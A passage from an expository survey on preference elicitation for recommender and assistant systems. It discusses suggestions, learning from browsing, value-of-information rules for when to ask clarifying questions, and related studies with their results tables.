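Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions, which are options that aren't the best match now but probably would be if the user stated one more preference. An option becomes a contender if no other option is at least as good on every stated preference and better on one. The method estimates the chance of this as:

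chance = 1 − Π (1 − P_i × δ_i)

The product is over the features the user hasn't mentioned. P_i is the chance that the user cares about feature i, and δ_i is the chance that a preference about it would favour this option over everything that currently ranks above it. For the 600-franc studio, P is 0.5 for each feature, and δ is 0.5 for the type of housing, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furnishing. The studio's chance is therefore 1 − (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75), or 49%.

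Simply showing something different would work less well. The 650-franc apartment differs from the first room in every respect, but each of its features is also available somewhere cheaper. The 700-franc studio is the closest to the university, but it makes living nearby look more expensive than it is.

### Does a suggestion bring out hidden preferences?

Viappiani and colleagues tested the method on real student housing. One version of their website showed the six best matches, and the other showed the three best matches and three suggestions. Among 63 students who used the site in the winter of 2004–05, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial list, compared with 0.64 for those who did not. Both groups went through about three rounds of criticism.

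To test whether this led to better choices, the researchers had 40 volunteers search with both versions, in different orders. The volunteers then read all 100 listings and picked the one they liked best. The table shows how many had already found that listing in their searches.

| Order | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

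The paper's headline improvement of 78% is the rise from 45% to 80% between people's first and second searches. Practice might explain some of that rise, but the other group didn't improve on their second attempt. The cleanest comparison is between the two groups' first searches, 45% against 72%. The gap is large, but with about 20 people in each group it could still be chance. The suggestions didn't seem to require extra effort from users, since first searches took about as long with them as without and needed fewer rounds.

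Stating more preferences probably explains part of the benefit. Among people who missed their favourite on the first search, 83% of those who then stated more preferences found it on the second, compared with 45% of the rest. But people may state more preferences because they are better informed. A formal test of whether the extra preferences explained the improvement was inconclusive.

The studies also don't show that this way of choosing suggestions is better than any other, because they compared it only with having no suggestions. In simulations, the method uncovered far more hidden preferences than random or deliberately varied examples did. But the simulated users stated a hidden preference exactly when a suggestion would benefit from it, which is the behaviour the method assumes.

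People also chose more expensive housing when they saw suggestions, at an average of 570 francs instead of 532. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of satisfaction. The suggestions might equally have persuaded people to spend more, which would be a concern on a website that earns a commission.

### Learning from what people choose to look at

Users steer a search by browsing, even if they never state a preference. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) used this browsing as training data. They asked 25 people to design signals for a small wheeled robot that finds lost items, such as one to show that it is searching. Participants could browse up to a hundred videos, sounds or head movements at a time and try any of them on the robot. They could also pick the best of three options shown by the system.

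On average, people tried 73 options while browsing, at about 9 seconds each, and answered 15 of the system's questions, at about 27 seconds each. People often tried options just to see what the robot could do, so the faster pace doesn't mean browsing was three times as informative. But they were browsing for their own purposes, so the data required no extra work from them.

The method uses browsing to learn which features matter to people in general. It represents every option as a list of numbers, and adjusts the lists so that options a person tried end up close together and far from the ones that person ignored. For two options from one of these sets, A and P, and an option N from the other, it minimises:

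loss = max(distance(A, P) − distance(A, N) + margin, 0)

The loss is zero when the distance from A to N exceeds the distance from A to P by at least the margin. In the lunch app, the method could reveal a feature that the designers never listed. If people who open the menu of one quiet restaurant tend to open the menus of other quiet ones, it would group these restaurants together, even though nobody had mentioned noise.

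These features don't capture any one person's preferences, so a new user still has to give feedback. They are meant to help the system learn from that feedback faster. To test this, Dennler and colleagues had 42 other people rank sets of five options. They then scored how closely the system's estimate matched each person's favourite over 100 comparisons derived from the rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores below are for lists of eight numbers.

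| Type of signal | Best features learned with browsing data | Best features learned without it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Sounds | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Head movements | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Browsing data improved the best score for every type of signal, and did so for people who had supplied none of that data. However, the researchers tried three versions of their method, and a different one scored best for each type of signal. The version that did best on sounds scored only 0.01 on head movements. A designer would therefore need test data from real users to know which version to choose. When the researchers used larger networks to predict people's rankings of head movements, features from an untrained network did as well as any.

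Dennler and colleagues also expect browsing to become less useful as people get to know a robot. Someone who has already found the signals they like has little reason to look at others.

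## When guidance repays the effort

People who browse a robot's signals out of curiosity supply data for free. Most other guidance takes effort, so a system needs some way to tell whether an answer will be worth the trouble of giving it. The usual measure is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. A system should ask when that improvement exceeds the cost of answering:

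Σ P(answer) × U(best option after that answer) − U(best option now) > cost of answering

The sum is over the possible answers, and each U is an expected utility given what the system would know at that point.

### One question about two lunches

Suppose the lunch app has to choose between the noodle bar and the curry house, and estimates a 60% chance that the user would be happier at the noodle bar. The right lunch is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. If the app doesn't ask, it picks the noodle bar, which is worth 6 points on average. The benefit of asking depends on how often the user's answer is right, since people can misjudge what they will enjoy.

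| How often the answer is right | Belief in the noodle bar after "noodle bar" | After "curry house" | Expected points | Value of the answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 10 | 4 | 0.97 bits |
| 80% | 86% | 27% | 8 | 2 | 0.27 bits |
| 60% | 69% | 50% | 6 | 0 | 0.03 bits |

A perfect answer adds 4 points, so the app should ask when the effort of answering amounts to less than 4 points for the user. An answer that is right 80% of the time adds 2 points. One that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because an answer of "curry house" lowers the app's belief to 50%, which gives it no reason to switch. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) include permissions in the same argument. They say an answer has no positive information value if it leaves the system's beliefs, its permissions and the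 value of its later actions unchanged.

The value of an answer is therefore different from its information gain, which active query selection usually maximises. A recruiter could ask a candidate either whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. As De Lima and Yang (2026) point out in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, each answer can provide one bit, but the two differ greatly in value to the recruiter.

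The same thing happens with the three kinds of lunch user from the first section. After the user has picked the noodle bar over the curry house, learning for certain what they mind most would provide 1.43 bits of information. That knowledge is worth 0.18 units of utility if the next choice is between the noodle bar and the taqueria, but 1.04 if it is between the taqueria and the bistro.

The calculation assumes there is a decision to improve, and De Lima and Yang object that open-ended conversations may not have one. For example, an interviewer who happens to learn that a candidate worked at NASA can ask about things that weren't on any list. The objection matters less for a lunch app, which always has to choose a lunch.

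### Asking compared with being corrected

The app could also propose the noodle bar and wait for the user to object. If an answer and a correction would teach it the same thing, asking is better when:

cost of asking < chance of a wrong attempt × cost of a wrong attempt

Here the app has a 40% chance of guessing wrong. If it gets feedback only after the user has eaten a disappointing lunch, the penalty for a mistake is 10 points, and asking first is worthwhile if its penalty is below 4. If the user can tap "no, the curry house" before ordering, the penalty for a mistake might be 1 point, and asking is worthwhile only if its penalty is below 0.4. Answering a question also takes about one tap, so in this case the app should just make its proposal.

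An unreliable answer lowers these limits. An answer that is right 80% of the time cuts the chance of a wrong attempt from 40% to 20%, so the penalty for asking must be below 2 points in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Corrections can also provide less information than answers. With two restaurants, rejecting one identifies the other as the user's choice, but with ten, a bare "no" leaves nine possibilities. Coactive feedback mostly avoids this problem because the user names a better option.

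### Using the answer again

An answer that isn't worth the user's effort for one lunch can be worth it over several. If answering subtracts c points once and adds v points to each decision it applies to, it is worth the effort when the number of those decisions, the horizon H, is greater than c/v. For example, if explaining a preference subtracts 5 points, H must be greater than 5/v.

| How often the answer is right | Gain per lunch | Lunches needed to repay 5 points |
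|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 60% | 0 | Never |

This assumes that the app uses the answer every time, so an app that sometimes forgets would need more lunches.

The table's figures also apply only if the app wouldn't have learned the preference by itself. If the user's reaction to the first lunch would have revealed it, even a perfect answer gains 4 points only once, which is less than the 5 points of effort however long the horizon. Reusing an answer therefore helps most when the user's reactions are hard to interpret or slow to arrive.

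Users who volunteer guidance face the same calculation but lack different information. They know what they would say but not what the app has already inferred, so they may explain at length a preference it has learned. An app that displays its current estimate of their preferences would help them avoid this.

### A language model that estimates the value

Real requests don't come with probabilities, so in *Value of Information*, published in January, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate how likely the user is to want each possible thing. The model also writes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each question, it predicts the possible replies, updates the probabilities after each reply, and calculates how much better its final choice would be. The system asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts once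 no question's value exceeds its penalty.

The researchers tested the method in four domains:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, for 1 point;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, using real conversations between doctors and patients, for 10 points;
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose, given five of their earlier choices;
- shopping online from requests with details such as size and colour removed.

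They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's reported confidence reached a set level. Each question lowered the score by 0.01 or 0.05 points, amounts that Dong and colleagues chose rather than measured. The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, after these deductions. The paper combines the first two domains into one score, with ten animal games for every diagnosis.

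| Domain | Cost per question | Never asking | Best alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnoses | 0.01 | 0.70 | 14.40 (up to 20 questions) | 14.14 |
| Animals and diagnoses | 0.05 | 0.70 | 8.30 (10 questions) | 9.07 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 (3 or 4 questions) | 0.35 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 (2 questions) | 0.25 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.60 (until 90% confident) | 0.60 |
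| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.54 (never asking) | 0.52 |

The value-of-information method's main advantage is that it needs no tuning. The best alternative changes from row to row, and a designer would have to find it by trial and error for every task and cost. The value-of-information method came close to or beat the best alternative in every row, but it lost to never asking in one, so relying on it isn't always safe.

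Two examples show how the value-of-information method takes the stakes into account. Each question deducted 0.05 points. When guessing an animal was worth 1 point, the method stopped after eight questions with the right guess, while a rule of stopping at 90% confidence would have taken 17. When a diagnosis was worth 10 points, the method continued to 13 questions, while the 90% rule would have stopped after nine with the wrong disease.

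It did worse when the penalty for each question was high. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animals and diagnoses, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10, while the best alternative scored 2.28. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. A system with accurate probabilities shouldn't do worse than never asking, because it can decline to ask. The model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

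On flights, GPT-4.1 seems to have made the opposite mistake and asked too few questions. When the system used the true penalty of 0.05 per question, it asked 0.82 questions on average and scored 0.25. When it assumed a penalty of 0.01, it asked 1.49 on average and would have scored 0.28 even with 0.05 deducted for each question.

The size of the benefit is rather uncertain because the paper reports different leads for the same model, task and cost. The headline lead of 1.36 points comes from the Gemini tests on the animals and diagnoses at a cost of 0.05, but the main results give a lead of only 0.26. At a cost of 0.01, the lead is 0.34 in those tests and 1.42 in the main results.

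### Counting what corrections teach

Dong and colleagues' system makes one final choice, so it can't learn from being wrong. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, introduced a method called REVOIR that allows for a second attempt. It compares two quantities:

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

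value of acting = expected reward now + chance of a correction × (expected reward of the second attempt − cost of the correction)

REVOIR calculates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely interpretation. In the lunch example, that chance would be 40%. It asks only if asking has the higher value.

The first test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. A simulated user knew which version was meant, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The researchers also scored the user's effort on each message by word count. The effort score is 0 up to a threshold, then rises to 1 at twice that threshold. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with thresholds of 300 words for messages the user reads and 150 for messages the user writes.

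| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.569 |
| Same method, maximising information | 8.2 | 0.529 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.556 |
| Ask until sure enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Model judges for itself | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |

When the user could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions. Questions and corrections together fell from 5.2 to 3.6, while they rose for every other method in the table. Scores differed much less, and there was little room for improvement: a method that never asked questions scored 0.495, and a model that could see the correct answer scored only 0.619. The result is therefore stronger evidence that REVOIR interrupts the user less than that it gives better answers.

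The second test involved cooking for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR used a larger Llama model and could not undo its actions. It satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when given examples of other users' preferences, and 49.5% without them. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR did with examples. Asking at every step satisfied about as many preferences as REVOIR did without examples, but took 11 times as many questions.

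The cooking test set a penalty of 0.0005 per question, on a scale where 1 means satisfying every preference. A question was therefore worth asking if it raised satisfaction by just 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR must have skipped most questions because it predicted almost no benefit from them, so the test gives little evidence of how well it weighs a user's effort. The word budgets have a similar limitation, since ten short questions count for no more than one.

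REVOIR performed fairly well with inattentive simulated users, who brushed off a fifth of its requests with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." Nguyen-Hien and colleagues haven't tested it in live conversations with people, but they had nine people read logged conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, including six that conflicted with what the user was supposed to mean. Real users may therefore let more mistakes pass, in which case a system that relies on corrections would learn less from them than from simulated users.

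Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided having to ask or guess by covering several interpretations in one answer. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. It helped that the scoring didn't penalise length, but an app can often cover several interpretations too, for example by showing both restaurants.

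### Asking after the user has tried the options

In the two-lunch example, an answer that was right 60% of the time was worthless, while one that was right 80% of the time was worth 2 points a lunch. A user might be right 60% of the time before eating at either restaurant, and 80% of the time after a meal at each. Experiential elicitation builds on the idea that people judge options more easily and accurately during or soon after experiencing them. Exploration can therefore make later guidance easier to give and more reliable. Suppose the user loses 5 points altogether by tasting both dishes and then answering. Asking without the tasting would never be worthwhile, but asking after it would be worthwhile by the third lunch.

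Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, applied this to a home system that weighs comfort against changing electricity prices. It might ask how much money the user would have to save to accept a house one degree warmer for an hour. The researchers assumed that each question has a cost in dollars:

cost = fixed cost + a × (difference + distance from experience) + b / (1 + e^difference)

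The difference is how far apart the two conditions in the question are. The distance from experience is how far both are from the nearest conditions the user has experienced. It grows by 1% for every hour since that experience, so it is 1.27 times as large after a day and 5.3 times as large after a week. The last term makes a question harder if the two conditions are almost indistinguishable. The error in the user's answer follows the same formula without that term.

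The experiment used simulated users and real weather data from Austin, Texas, over 1,000 hours. Total reward is the value of comfort minus the cost of electricity and a penalty for questions. The discounted column gives more weight to earlier hours.

| Strategy | Total reward | Discounted reward | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask if the value exceeds the cost | $892 | $64.60 | 180 |
| Ask every hour | $664 | $48.00 | 1,000 |
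| Ask every hour, stop after 200 | $861 | $55.00 | 200 |
| Leave the heating and cooling off | $514 | $57.30 | 0 |
| Know the user's preferences from the start | $1,248 | $124.60 | 0 |

Selective asking cost the user $58 in questions instead of $348 and controlled the temperature only slightly worse. Asking 200 questions at the start earned almost as much in total. But the user had to answer them all before seeing most of the benefit, so on the discounted measure this strategy did worse than leaving the system off.

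These results support selective asking more than they support the experiential part. The selective strategy's questions cost 32 cents each on average, compared with 35 cents for asking every hour, so it gained by asking more valuable questions rather than by waiting for easy moments. All the strategies asked about conditions the house might be in an hour later, which kept every question close to the user's experience. The system also never created an unfamiliar condition to ask about it. Perrault and Boutilier prove with a constructed example that doing so can be worthwhile, but they didn't test it.

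Giving people experience with the alternatives can also take a lot of effort. In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012), users did ten small tasks with each of two alternatives before saying which they preferred, or 20 tasks per comparison. That much effort might make sense for software someone uses every day, but hardly for a choice they make once.

### Effort is hard to put into points

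The researchers chose the penalty for effort themselves in all of these methods. Workload questionnaires can show that one kind of question is more tiring than another, but not how many bad lunches a user would accept to avoid a tiring question. An error in the penalty matters only if it changes whether the app asks. If an answer is worth 2 points and the correct penalty is 1, an app that uses a penalty of 1.5 still asks. An app that uses a penalty of 3 doesn't ask, and the user misses a net gain of 1 point.

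Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on what other work the agent has. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who supervises several AI agents. They assign separate penalties to interrupting the person, taking the person's time to answer, and each period that a task remains unfinished. An agent with other work can do better by asking early, because the answer may arrive while it works on something else, whereas an agent with no other work may do better by searching for the answer first. In one of their examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added.

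The best order for answering questions also depends on which other questions are waiting. Suppose one agent has an urgent question and a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, while another has a less urgent question and a 10% chance. If these are the only two questions, the person should answer the urgent one first. If a third agent joins with a question only the person can answer, the person should start with the less urgent of the original two, because the urgent agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free to help the third. The right order lowers the total cost by only about 4% in this example, but it shows that giving each question a fixed priority can't always produce the best order.

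### Some questions pay only together

Dong and colleagues, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, and Perrault and Boutilier all estimate the value of a question as if it were the last. This can make a useful series of questions look worthless. In the two-lunch example, an answer that is right 60% of the time has no value by itself, so the app wouldn't ask the question. But if the answer is "curry house", which happens 48% of the time, the app's confidence in the other lunch falls to 50%, and a different question of the same reliability would then be worth 1 point. The two-step plan is worth 0.48 points before subtracting the effort of answering, and it takes 1.48 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if the effort per question is less than about 0.32 points.

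This assumes that the errors in the two answers are independent. Asking the same thing twice would probably just get the same mistake twice.

Calculating every possible series of questions quickly becomes impractical, but a model can learn from whole conversations. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from descriptions of photographs and had a small language model ask a simulated user about them. They rewarded the model for the share of missing details in its final description, so a question could earn credit for leading to a useful later one. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78% of the details and the untrained one 28%. Without questions, the two recovered about 14% and 15%, so the training improved the questions rather than the guessing.

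The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate photographs with both models. Participants could answer up to 15 questions and stop at any point. With the trained model, they got significantly closer matches from fewer questions and in less total time. Because participants chose when to stop, the researchers didn't have to assign a value to their effort. Few other studies show real users getting a better result in less time.

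The human study, though, tested only which questions to ask, not when to stop, because both models kept asking until the participant stopped them or reached the limit. In simulations where the trained models decided when to stop, they usually stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training with impatient simulated users gave no clear advantage, even when the model was tested on impatient users.

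### Answers go out of date

Reuse is worth less if the user's tastes change. If an answer has a chance d of expiring before each new lunch, its total value over H lunches is:

total value = v × [1 − (1 − d)^H] / d

An answer that adds 2 points per lunch and has a 10% chance of expiring each time is worth at most 20 points. If the chance is 50%, it is worth at most 4 points, which is too little to justify an effort of 5 points.

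Perrault and Boutilier tested how their system handled changing conditions by running it for 500 hours of winter, 500 of summer and then the same 500 hours of winter again. The quality of its decisions fell by about 17% when summer began. The strategies that had used up their allowance of questions performed badly, while the selective strategy started asking more. When winter returned, the selective strategy didn't increase its questioning again, because it already had good answers for those conditions.

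However, this experiment changed only the weather, not the simulated users' tastes. Someone who has started working from home might want a warmer house in their second winter. A system that is confident in last winter's answers would calculate little value in asking again, because it assumes those answers still hold. To detect the change, it would have to become less certain of old answers over time, or treat a run of corrections as a reason to ask again. How quickly its certainty should fade depends on the answer. Most people in the study of written profiles still stood by their statements after two years, but a request like "no curry today" applies for only a day.
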